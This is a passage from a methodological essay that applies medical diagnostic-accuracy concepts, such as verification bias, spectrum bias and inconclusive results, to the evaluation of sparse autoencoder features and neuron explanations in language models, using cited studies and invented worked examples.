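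Ma and colleagues disagree. They reanalysed the 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data, and found a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, almost the same as when they left those scans out. Intention to diagnose gave 91.7% and 76.2%. In simulations where 10% of results were unreadable at random, intention to diagnose understated sensitivity by 12.6% of its true value and specificity by 11.9%, while leaving the results out gave nearly correct figures.

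In all of these simulations, readability depended only on the disease, so they do not show that exclusion is safe for real heart scans. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict when readability depends on anything else.

In their intention-to-diagnose reanalysis, sensitivity equals the sensitivity among readable scans multiplied by the share of diseased patients whose scans were readable. The fall from 98.0% to 91.7% therefore implies that about 6% of patients with the disease had unreadable scans. The same calculation for specificity gives about 13% of patients without the disease, so readability depended on whether a patient had it. Readability may also have depended on what the scan would have shown, since Pavlou and colleagues note that scans are especially hard to evaluate where vessels contain calcium deposits. Doctors forced to interpret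 those scans would probably make more mistakes than usual.

Part of the disagreement arises because the two methods estimate different things. Leaving out unreadable scans estimates how often a readable scan is right, while intention to diagnose estimates how often a doctor who orders a scan gets a right answer from it. The second estimate is harsh, because a doctor who cannot read a scan will usually order another test instead of guessing. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019), an analysis of individual patient data, explicitly uses intention to diagnose as a worst case.

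Unreadable scans have a larger effect when they are more common. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), the investigators could not evaluate 78 of 285 vessels in candidates for a heart valve replacement. Including those vessels cut precision from 56% to 27% and overall accuracy from 87% to 66%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, which suggests the team counted the unreadable vessels as positive.

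Valid inconclusive results can have just as large an effect. Shinkins and colleagues use data from a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Five of 747 results were unreadable because of technical failures. The investigators found no link between these failures and cancer, so they reported them and left them out. Another 111 scans, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive, and accuracy depended heavily on what happened to them:

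| | Inconclusive scans left out | Inconclusive scans counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 95% |
| Specificity | 100% | 83% |
| Precision | 99% | 58% |

Counting these scans as positive matches what doctors would do, because a patient with an inconclusive scan would still need a cystoscopy, an examination of the inside of the bladder. The published percentages imply that about 20% of all patients had cancer, compared with roughly 10% of those with inconclusive scans. An inconclusive scan therefore made cancer less likely but didn't rule it out, so these results were intermediate by Simel and colleagues' definition.

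Shinkins and colleagues also calculate that 84% of all valid scans gave a correct answer, compared with 99% when they left out the inconclusive scans.

### Why average explanation scores have less protection

The usual interpretability score is a mean explanation score over features of every kind, so it changes with the mix of features, as the precision of a diagnostic test changes with the mix of patients. Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem because each is a rate within one group. Sensitivity, for example, is measured only among people with the disease, so the number of such people in the study does not affect it.

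Suppose half of a network's features follow a simple pattern and have explanations that score 0.9, while the other half follow no simple pattern and have explanations that score 0.5. The mean over all features is 0.7. If a filter removes 10% of the features with a simple pattern and 60% of those without one, at random within each group, the mean over the remaining features rises to 0.78, although no explanation has changed.

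Interpretability researchers leave features out for several reasons. The medical categories suggest how to treat each reason, although the matches below are an inference.

| Why the feature was left out | Closest medical result | Would repeating the test help? |
|---|---|---|
| It never fired on the sample text | Missing | Usually, with different text |
| It fired on too few passages | Uninterpretable, like a spoiled sample | Usually, with more text |
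| It fired only weakly | Valid but inconclusive | Probably not |
| Its explanation got a middling score | Intermediate | Sometimes, with different examples |
| Its explanation scored no better than chance | Negative | Sometimes, with a different kind of test |

The last row describes the most serious case. A team that drops explanations because they scored badly removes the method's failures, and the mean score of the rest depends mostly on where the team set the cut-off. Paulo and colleagues note that bad explanations are easy to filter out when scoring takes little compute. Filtering is useful for building a catalogue of features, but the catalogue's average score would not measure how well the method works.

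### Features that rarely fire

Paulo and colleagues counted how often features fired in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, an open model. Their main text sample was 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 dataset, and they also tried the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoders' training data.

| Features per layer | Text | Passage length (tokens) | Never fired | Fired about 200 times or fewer |
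|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | not reported | about 10% |

Nearly all the silent features fired on different text, so they are more like missing results than negative ones. A team that calls them "dead" after testing one dataset would usually be wrong.

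It is less clear whether leaving out rare features raises or lowers the average score. Tian and colleagues worried that this filtering favours simpler features, but Smith and colleagues found that frequent features tended to have worse explanations. If so, dropping the rare ones would make a method look worse than it is. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile, even though far more features fired often enough on the Pile to be tested. This is weak evidence that the rare features were not much harder to explain.

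Features that rarely fire can still distort comparisons between autoencoders. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the share of such features was three times as large in the larger autoencoder as in the smaller one. They suggest that the larger one learned more features specific to particular datasets, which would explain the difference. Their test uses 100 passages on which a feature fires, so it probably left out a larger share of the larger autoencoder's features. That could affect the comparison, because the larger autoencoder's median detection score was only 0.04 higher, at 0.74 compared with 0.70.

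### Features that fail a filter

*ScopeSAE* introduces a sparse autoencoder that can draw on a different layer of the model for each token, and compares it with several other designs. The test keeps only features that have an activation above 15 and are active in at least four contexts across 10 million tokens. The paper calls these features "interpretable", although neither condition checks whether anyone could describe what a feature responds to. GPT-4o then reads the strongest examples for 100 of these features and rates each feature from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions).

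| | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Fired at least once | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Passed the filter | 5,319 (32%) | 2,784 (17%) | 2,916 (18%) |
| Features rated | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean rating | 4.44 | 4.25 | 4.15 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the features failed the filter, and almost all of those had fired at least once.

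The filter excludes features for two reasons that medical researchers would treat differently. A feature that was active in only three contexts is like a spoiled sample, and more text might bring it above the limit. A feature that fires in thousands of contexts but never above 15 has been tested adequately, and more text would probably not change its result, so excluding it is like excluding an inconclusive CT scan. ScopeSAE reports one combined count, so a reader cannot tell how many features failed for each reason.

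Weakly firing features are probably also less consistent, in which case the ratings overstate how interpretable a typical feature is. The ranking of the three designs is more reliable. ScopeSAE has the highest rating and the highest share of features that pass, so it would stay ahead of TopK if the failing features in both designs had the same average rating, as long as that average was no higher than about 4.8. The ranking could change if ScopeSAE's failing features were much worse than TopK's.

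The fixed threshold also causes a problem when the paper compares language models. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 6% of ScopeSAE's features pass (433 of 7,168), compared with 43% for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B (14,022 of 32,768). Some of the growth in the number of features may come from the filter, though the paper takes it as a sign that larger models contain more factors that an autoencoder can separate.

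ScopeSAE rescales each list of activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A list of d numbers then has a length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) of √d. That is about 30 for the smallest model, with 896 numbers per list, and 64 for the largest, with 4,096. Because of how the autoencoder is built, a feature's activation equals the length of what it adds to the reconstruction before the rescaling is undone. To pass the threshold of 15, a feature must therefore contribute about half the list's length in the smallest model but only about 23% in the largest. A threshold set as a fraction of √d would make the comparison fairer.

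### Features that only a different test can read

A feature may also get a poor explanation because of how researchers searched for one. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires in passages about food, often leftovers. When they showed the explainer model a random sample of the passages where the feature fired, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which got a detection score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. When they showed it the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote an explanation that included the food theme, and the score rose to 0.89. A team that had used only random passages would have recorded the feature as unexplained.

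For other features, choosing different passages may not help much, because the pattern lies in what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. A different method may work better for such features, just as a different test may work better than another ultrasound when the appendix is hidden behind the bowel.

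The team's alternative is an intervention score. They take prompts on which a feature fires, increase its activation while the model continues the text, and have a language model describe which outputs the change promotes. A scorer model then reads continuations produced with and without the change. If z is the description and p is the probability that the scorer gives it, the score is

S = E[log p(z | text with the change)] − E[log p(z | text without it)]

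where E is an average over prompts and continuations. A high score means that the description fits the altered text much better than the ordinary text. The team compares features at the same strength of intervention, measured by how far it shifts the model's predictions, because a strong enough change could force almost any feature to produce an obvious pattern.

In the layer that contains the reputation feature, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. The descriptions scored better than both descriptions shuffled between features and descriptions of features from an untrained autoencoder. So some features that look unreadable from their inputs have a describable effect. But the relationship was weak, and intervention scores were low throughout the early layers, so this test would find describable effects for few features there.

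It does not help with rare features either. Paulo and colleagues excluded features that fired on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens, which would remove about 30% of the features in the larger Gemma autoencoder before the intervention test began.

Using two tests also gives a meaningless feature two chances to pass. If each test wrongly passes 5% of such features, and the errors are independent, almost 10% will pass at least one. A team that counts a feature as explained if it passes either test should therefore measure how often random descriptions pass under the same rule.

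### A three-row table for components

Shinkins and colleagues recommend giving valid inconclusive results a third row in the usual table of test results, and reporting invalid results separately with their causes. (Simel and colleagues had put all inconclusive results in the third row.) The same layout works for components if researchers have a slower, more thorough check to use as the reference standard, such as having people study each feature using long passages and interventions.

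In an invented example with 10,000 features, 1,500 fired too rarely to test, which leaves 8,500 for the table. For simplicity, assume that whenever a feature follows a simple pattern and the method gives a clear explanation, the explanation describes that pattern.

| Result of the automated method | Thorough check finds a simple pattern | Thorough check finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
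| Inconclusive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| No explanation | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 2,500 | 8,500 |

The method's apparent accuracy depends on what happens to the middle row:

| Treatment of inconclusive features | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| Counted as unexplained | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Counted as errors (intention to diagnose) | 75% | 40% | 75% |

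The best way to count inconclusive features depends, as in medicine, on how people will use the results. It makes sense for a catalogue to count them as unexplained, because someone who looks up a feature and finds only a vague explanation has learned little. Safety researchers searching for features that represent something dangerous are more like doctors looking for bladder cancer. If the researchers would investigate every feature they cannot rule out, they should group the inconclusive features with the suspicious ones and report how much extra work that creates.

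The 1,500 features that fired too rarely belong in a note beside the table, along with the text the researchers used to test them. These features still count in any claim about the whole autoencoder. The method has a precision of 90% in two of the three calculations, but it correctly explained only 4,500 of the 10,000 features, or 45%.

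## Checking only the cases a feature flags

Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading passages where it fires, which reveals its false alarms but not the passages it missed. Doctors face the same problem when they biopsy only patients who test positive.

### Partial verification bias

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term partial verification for a study in which some people take the index test but never get the reference standard. The study is biased if the choice of whom to check depends on the test result, or on anything else related to the disease. Older names for this bias are work-up bias and referral bias.

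Sometimes a negative result can't be checked. Before operating on a patient with cancer of the oesophagus, doctors may use a PET scan to look for tumours elsewhere in the body. Possible tumours appear as hotspots, which a doctor can biopsy. If the scan shows no hotspots, the doctor has nowhere to take a biopsy from.

In other cases the check is too dangerous, or doctors don't carry it out. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of prostate cancer screening in which 145 of 1,000 men had results that called for a biopsy. For unknown reasons, 54 of them never had one.

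The invented test from earlier, which flags 80 of 100 people with a disease and 90 of 900 without it, shows the effect. Suppose all 170 people with a positive result have a biopsy, but only a random tenth of the 830 with a negative result do. Those 83 people would include about 2 of the 20 whose disease the test missed. The test flagged 80 of the 82 people whose biopsies found the disease, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%. Its specificity appears to be 47% (81 of 171) instead of 90%, because the biopsies cover all the false positives but only a tenth of the true negatives.

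In general, let a be the share of flagged cases that get checked and b the share of unflagged cases. If the choice depends only on the test result, then

apparent sensitivity = (a × sensitivity) / (a × sensitivity + b × (1 − sensitivity))

apparent specificity = (b × specificity) / (b × specificity + a × (1 − specificity))

Selective checking multiplies the ratio of caught to missed cases by a/b and divides the ratio of correct negatives to false alarms by the same number. If doctors check only positive results, b is zero, so sensitivity appears to be 100% and specificity 0%, however good the test is.

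Precision stays correct. It was 47% in the full table (80 of 170), and it is still 47% among the people who had a biopsy. With T for the test result, D for the disease and V equal to 1 for people who were checked, the reason is that

P(D = 1 | T = 1, V = 1) = P(D = 1 | T = 1)

whenever V and D are independent among people with the same test result. The share of negative results that are correct, called the negative predictive value, is unaffected for the same reason. This is the reverse of the situation with unreadable scans, where results that went missing for reasons related only to the disease left sensitivity and specificity intact but changed precision.

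The measured precision can become biased if doctors also use other information to decide whom to check. Suppose they biopsy only the 100 people with a positive result who also have symptoms. If 65 of them have the disease, precision will appear to be 65%.

Verification bias used to be very common in medical research, and may still be. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54%. An older review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

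### When negative results get a weaker check

Some studies check everyone but use a better reference standard for people who test positive than for those who test negative. De Groot and colleagues call the resulting error differential verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues note that this design tends to overstate both sensitivity and specificity.

Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues, for example, tested whether people who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray (*Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*). Of 1,740 patients at five English emergency departments, 1,138 could not straighten the elbow, which counted as a positive result, and 521 of those had a fracture. Adults with a positive result had an X-ray. The team instead phoned most patients with a negative result 7–10 days later and recalled them for an X-ray only if they still had problems.

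The team followed up 598 of the 602 patients with a negative result and found 17 fractures. They reported a sensitivity of 96.8% (521 of 538) and a negative predictive value of 97.2%.

However, 181 of the 598 had an X-ray at their first visit anyway, and 14 of the 17 fractures were in this group. The fracture rate was 7.7% among those who had an immediate X-ray and 0.7% (3 of 417) among the rest. Either the phone calls missed fractures, or doctors had ordered X-rays for the patients most likely to have fractures.

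De Groot and colleagues corrected the results by assuming that the 181 were a random sample of patients with a negative result. Under this assumption, the published counts imply about 46 fractures instead of 17, which lowers both the sensitivity and the negative predictive value to about 92%.

That correction probably goes too far. Of the 181 patients, 123 were children, whom doctors could X-ray at their own discretion, and 12 of the 14 fractures were among them. The other 58 were adults, and 52 of those had an X-ray only because temporary staff misunderstood the study's rules or didn't know them, which is much closer to random selection. Two of the 58 had a fracture. That would put the sensitivity for adults at about 97%, compared with the reported 98.4%, though an estimate based on two fractures is very rough.

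The two reference standards also detect different kinds of injury. An X-ray can show a small fracture that would heal without treatment, while a phone call mostly finds injuries that still cause trouble a week later. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard, since a doctor might reasonably care more about either one.

### Reading a feature as a detector

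This invented example shows how large the bias can be when a feature is used to test for a concept. Of 100,000 passages, 1,000 mention dogs, and a feature fires on 400 of those and 100 others. A researcher labels all 500 passages where it fires and a random 995 of the 99,500 where it doesn't. About six of the 995 should mention dogs.

| | All passages: dogs | All passages: no dogs | Labelled passages: dogs | Labelled passages: no dogs |
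|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Feature does not fire | 600 | 98,900 | 6 | 989 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 406 | 1,089 |

If the researcher calculates accuracy directly from the labelled passages, the feature seems to catch nearly every mention of dogs, although it misses most of them:

| | All 100,000 passages | The 1,495 labelled passages | Only the 500 on which it fires |
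|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 90.8% | 0% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The ratio a/b is 100 here, because the researcher labelled every passage on which the feature fires and one in a hundred of the others. Giving each of the 995 passages a weight of 100 would correct the error on average, but the estimate would be imprecise because it would be based on about six mentions of dogs.

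The last column corresponds to the common practice of reading only the passages on which a feature fires. Few researchers would report the 100% as a measured sensitivity, but calling a feature "the dog feature" suggests a similar conclusion. Based on the 500 passages alone, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all the remaining passages mention dogs, to 100%, if none of them do.

An ordinary explanation score would not reveal the problem either. Suppose a scorer that recognises mentions of dogs perfectly gets 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 random ones on which it does not. It would classify 80 of the first 100 correctly and, on average, 99.4 of the second 100, for a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. If the feature caught all 1,000 mentions of dogs with the same precision, the score would be 90%. The scores are almost the same, even though the first feature misses 60%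 of the mentions, because random passages so rarely mention dogs.

Unlike doctors, interpretability researchers can check negative results without harming anyone. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for detection scoring, a language model could label all 100,000 passages for about $6. Labelling errors are a bigger obstacle than cost. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the passages that do not mention dogs as mentioning them, it would add 989 false misses to the 600 real ones.

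Checking the negatives with a quicker method would cause differential verification bias. Suppose a researcher reads the 500 passages on which the feature fires, but only runs a keyword search for "dog" on the rest. If the search finds only 150 of the 600 missed mentions, because the others use words such as "puppy" or "spaniel", the feature's sensitivity appears to be 73% (400 of 550) instead of 40%.

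### Testing features on newly written text

Tian and colleagues have a language model write test passages, so they don't have to search for ones the feature missed. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages that activate it, most of them strongly. They show these to GPT-4.1-mini, ask for ten new texts of the same kind, and record how many activate the feature.

The model sees the passages but no explanation of the feature. If it saw one, a low result could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the explanation is wrong. In early trials, the new texts made the feature fire less often when the team included an automated explanation. The team thinks this was because such explanations are sometimes too general. The test can measure sensitivity but not precision, like a medical study that recruits people already known to have a disease.

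As described earlier, 82 of 1,347 features with high explanation scores fired on half or fewer of their new texts. Ten texts are too few to measure any one feature's sensitivity accurately. A feature that would fire on 70% of such texts in the long run has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may be there by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 that fired on at most two. Explanation scores were also only weakly correlated with sensitivity (0.24), so a high score is a poor guide to how much a feature misses.

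The method depends on the new texts really being examples of what the feature detects. To test this, the team showed annotators 102 texts, each next to real passages on which a feature fires, without telling them where the text came from:

| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to make the feature fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the real passages |
| Another real passage on which the feature fires | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
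| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

The annotators applied the same standard to texts that made the feature fire and texts that did not, so this check also protects against differential verification bias. Chance could easily produce the difference between 79% and 83% in groups of this size. But the annotators judged only features with high explanation scores, so the result may not hold for features that are harder to describe.

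Average sensitivity was lower in larger sparse autoencoders. On one layer of the open model Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also declined with size in seven types of smaller autoencoder.

The true decline may be steeper. The team excluded 51% of features from the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% from the million-feature ones. One filter removed features that stopped firing on shortened passages, and these features may also fail to fire on new text. If so, the filter removed some of the least sensitive features, and possibly more of them from the larger autoencoders.

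The test also checks a feature only against the narrow concept it already fires on. If a feature fires only on dogs at the vet, the new texts will be about dogs at the vet, and the feature can score 100% while missing all other texts about dogs. That score is fair for the narrow concept, but it doesn't support labeling the feature "dogs".

### Testing neurons against their explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests the label itself. It examines 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from those whose explanations scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. (The paper counts about 1,700 such neurons, more than OpenAI originally reported.)

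The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To test whether the neuron fires on what the explanation describes, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. For the other set, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest.

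The paper treats the explanation as the test and reports an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. If the neuron is the test instead, precision and recall swap, so the average neuron had a sensitivity (recall) of 64% and a precision of 50%. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Another, for "color-related words", fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

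These were among the best-explained neurons in the model. Their low precision is not very surprising, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. But that does not explain why a neuron would fail to respond to a third of the examples of its own concept. The real share of missed examples may be higher, because GPT-3.5 probably listed typical examples more often than unusual ones.

The paper also explains how such neurons could have scored so well. OpenAI scored each neuron on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake affects the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

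Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the paper's own measure, which combines precision and recall. Every neuron in the sample scored at least 0.8, so the correlation would probably have been weak anyway. Still, the result suggests that choosing only the highest-scoring neurons would not have avoided the problem.

### Features that stop firing after a paraphrase

A feature can also fail to activate on a paraphrase of a text that activates it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features stayed active when such texts were paraphrased. It studied TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores on each input and set the others to zero.

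In an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 with 3,072 features and k = 32, rarer features stayed active on 65.0% of paraphrases. In one with 12,288 features and k = 128, they stayed active on 58.5%. The most common features stayed active on more than 95% in both autoencoders. On a separate, larger set of 1,712 pairs of texts, the rarer features in the bigger autoencoder stayed active on 46.7%.

Many of the failures had little to do with meaning. A feature whose score is barely in the top k can drop out if a slight change in wording raises another feature's score. The features closest to the cut-off dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. A researcher who reads only the passages on which such a feature fires would not see it drop out.

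Huang and colleagues' results partly conflict with those of Tian and colleagues. Huang and colleagues separately varied the number of features and k, the number active at once. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rarer features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the number of features made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the number of features grew and rose slightly when more were active at once.

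The two teams measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text before checking which features were active, although they had trained the autoencoders on single tokens. They also used much smaller autoencoders in their main experiments and reported the effect for rarer features separately. Both studies found that features fail to activate on text where they should, but the cause remains unclear.

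The paraphrase study also defines "rare" unusually, as active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, and its averages leave out features rarer than that. The largest autoencoder in the study, for the model Gemma 2 9B, had 65,536 features with at most 64 active at a time, so the average feature was active on no more than 0.1% of inputs, and at most a fifth could have reached 0.5%. The 64.7% sensitivity reported for that autoencoder therefore leaves out at least four fifths of its features.

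Features can also fail to activate when several concepts appear together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combined pairs of known features into artificial inputs and compared the autoencoder's response to each pair with its responses to each feature alone. Precision stayed close to 1 because the combined inputs rarely activated unexpected features, but recall fell because some expected features did not activate. The drop in recall was mild, and smaller in the settings with more known features. Ordinary text usually contains many concepts at once, so tests that use clear examples of one concept at a time may overstate sensitivity.

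### Concepts shared between several features

One objection to all of these tests is that a single feature may not be meant to detect a whole concept. A sparse autoencoder could have separate features for dog breeds, guide dogs and dogs as pets. Each would have a low sensitivity for "dogs", but together they might miss very little. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they write that high recall "is not crucial for a single latent" (feature).

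The objection is right that low sensitivity does not prove a feature is useless or that the autoencoder has lost the concept. But the claim is now about a group of features instead of a single feature, so the group must be tested as a whole. In the invented example, suppose a second feature fires on 300 of the 600 missed mentions of dogs and on 75 passages without dogs that the first feature had not flagged. Together, the two features would have a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 80%. If the second feature instead fired on 300 mentions that the first had already caught, along with the same 75 passages, sensitivity would stay at 40% and precision would fall to about 70%.

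Klotz and colleagues tested groups of autoencoder features on two image models, using photographs in which people had labelled traits of birds or everyday objects. For each label, they picked up to three features and counted the group as active if any of them fired. Groups matched the labels better than single features did in every type of autoencoder they tried. But all the autoencoders did much worse than a linear probe trained on the labels, so the groups recovered only part of the information in the image models.

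Some of the match was also due to chance, because a larger autoencoder has more features to choose from. Even untrained autoencoders matched the labels better when they were larger, so the team subtracted this effect from their scores. They also edited images to change one labelled property at a time, such as a bird's breast pattern, and checked whether the matching features responded. For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, increasing the size improved the matches but made the features respond much less to the edits, which suggests that many of the extra matches were coincidences.

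Counting a group as active when any member fires works poorly for some ways of splitting a concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split between one feature that detects stripes and another that detects bellies. A group that fires on either would also fire on plain bellies and striped wings. Detecting a striped belly would require both features to fire.

Groups of neurons gave similarly mixed results. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* trained a probe to predict whether text fits an explanation from one or more neurons with similar explanations, and compared them with neurons chosen at random. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

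| Neurons in the group | Similar explanations | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger groups did better, as the objection predicts, but random groups improved much faster with size. At 16 neurons, groups chosen for having the right explanations scored only 0.04 higher than random ones. The paper suggests that the most relevant neurons were already in the smaller groups. Information about the concept may also be spread so widely that a trained probe can find it in almost any 16 neurons. Either way, a good score for a large group is weak evidence that its members share the concept between them.

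Sometimes a group of features does cover what a single feature misses. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to fire on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Someone who reads only the passages on which the general feature fires would see plenty of mathematics and might never notice that algebra was missing. Tian and colleagues did not check whether other features fired on the texts that their features missed, so nobody knows how many of those failures are due to absorption.

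If a safety team monitors a single feature for harmful requests and it fires on 40% of them, the monitor misses the other 60%, even if other features in the model respond to those. The team could monitor a group of features instead, but if it read only the requests on which at least one of them fires, it still wouldn't know what share of harmful requests the group catches.

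## Testing on the strongest activations and the easiest contrasts

A test can be too easy even if researchers include passages that don't activate the feature. The activating passages may all be strong, obvious examples of the concept, and the others may be unrelated to it. Medical researchers call this kind of error "spectrum bias". It arises when the cases in a study are easier or more extreme than the cases the conclusion is about.

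### Very sick patients and very healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, when they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, such as those with mild and severe disease (recounted in Elie and Coste, 2008, *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*). One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. The test looked excellent in early studies that compared patients who had advanced bowel cancer with people who had no cancer, but it did much worse once researchers included early cancers and other diseases that raise levels of the protein.

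Studies that recruit patients and healthy controls separately are especially prone to this bias. Pavlou and colleagues write that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. They cite Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 accuracy studies, in which such designs overstated test performance about threefold.

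That doesn't mean that sensitivity tripled. The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. If a study overstates the odds ratio threefold, and the error affects both measures equally, the test will appear to have about 87% sensitivity and 94% specificity. An error of this size could mislead doctors, because the inflated figures still look plausible.

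A study can have the same problem without separate groups if the investigators pick which patients to include. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Others that did not do this found 100% sensitivity and at least 91.8% specificity, possibly because they left out people who were hard to scan.

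### When a difference between groups becomes a bias

Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a sensitivity measured in very sick patients is correct for those patients. An error arises only if someone applies the result to other people.

Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" for any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. They reserve "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios differ too, because a doctor would then misjudge a patient's probability of disease. They studied 1,781 women who had a smear test to check for cervical cancer and the abnormal cells that can precede it. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been sent to a clinic after an abnormal smear.

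| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Had the disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 12.3 | 2.3 |

By these figures, a positive smear raises the probability of disease for a woman at routine screening from 5% to about 41%. A doctor who used the clinic's likelihood ratio would estimate it at 12%.

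The clinic's patients made the test look more sensitive but less specific. The women there who didn't have the disease had already had a smear that looked abnormal, and many of them tested positive again. A selected group can therefore make a test look worse as well as better.

Part of the gap came from how pathologists read the smears. When pathologists reread them without knowing the women's histories, specificity at the clinic rose from 60% to 77%, and the setting no longer had a clear independent effect on the likelihood ratios. In the original readings, age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios, so Elie and Coste classify its influence there as an effect rather than a bias.

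Whether a feature explanation's score is biased depends on the claim it is used to support. A high score on strong activations is accurate for those activations, but it is biased if a reader takes it as a measure of how well the explanation predicts the feature's firing in general.

### Choosing passages by how strongly a feature fires

When researchers score an explanation, they first record the true activation on every passage and then use it to decide which passages the scorer sees. Because the truth affects which cases are tested, "verification bias" would be the wrong name for this problem. That term is for studies in which the test's result affects which cases are checked.

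Medicine has a sound version of this design. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) used data on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All of them had the reference standard, which found a clot in 289. To simulate having blood test results for only some of the patients without a clot, the team kept all 289 patients with one and drew 100 random samples from the other 1,006 at each of four sample sizes.

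Sensitivity and specificity stayed almost the same as in the full group, but precision rose from 30% to 60%. In the sample, which had equal numbers of patients with and without a clot, the blood test was positive in 271 patients with a clot and typically 178 without one. The team could recover the correct precision because they knew what share of the patients without a clot they had sampled. Each sampled patient without a clot stood for 3.48 such patients in the full group, and counting them that way brings precision back to 30%.

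The same reasoning applies to passages. Let D be 1 if the feature fires on a passage, T be 1 if the scorer predicts that it fires, and S be 1 if the passage is in the test. Then

P(T = 1 | D = 1, S = 1) = P(T = 1 | D = 1)

whenever S and T are independent among firing passages. Random sampling from the firing passages guarantees this. Choosing the strongest ones does not, because the scorer is likely to recognise strong examples more often.

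Suppose that a scorer recognises 95% of the strongest tenth of firing passages, 85% of the next four tenths and 60% of the weakest half. Its sensitivity depends on which passages enter the test:

| Firing passages in the invented test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All strengths, in their natural proportions | 73.5% |
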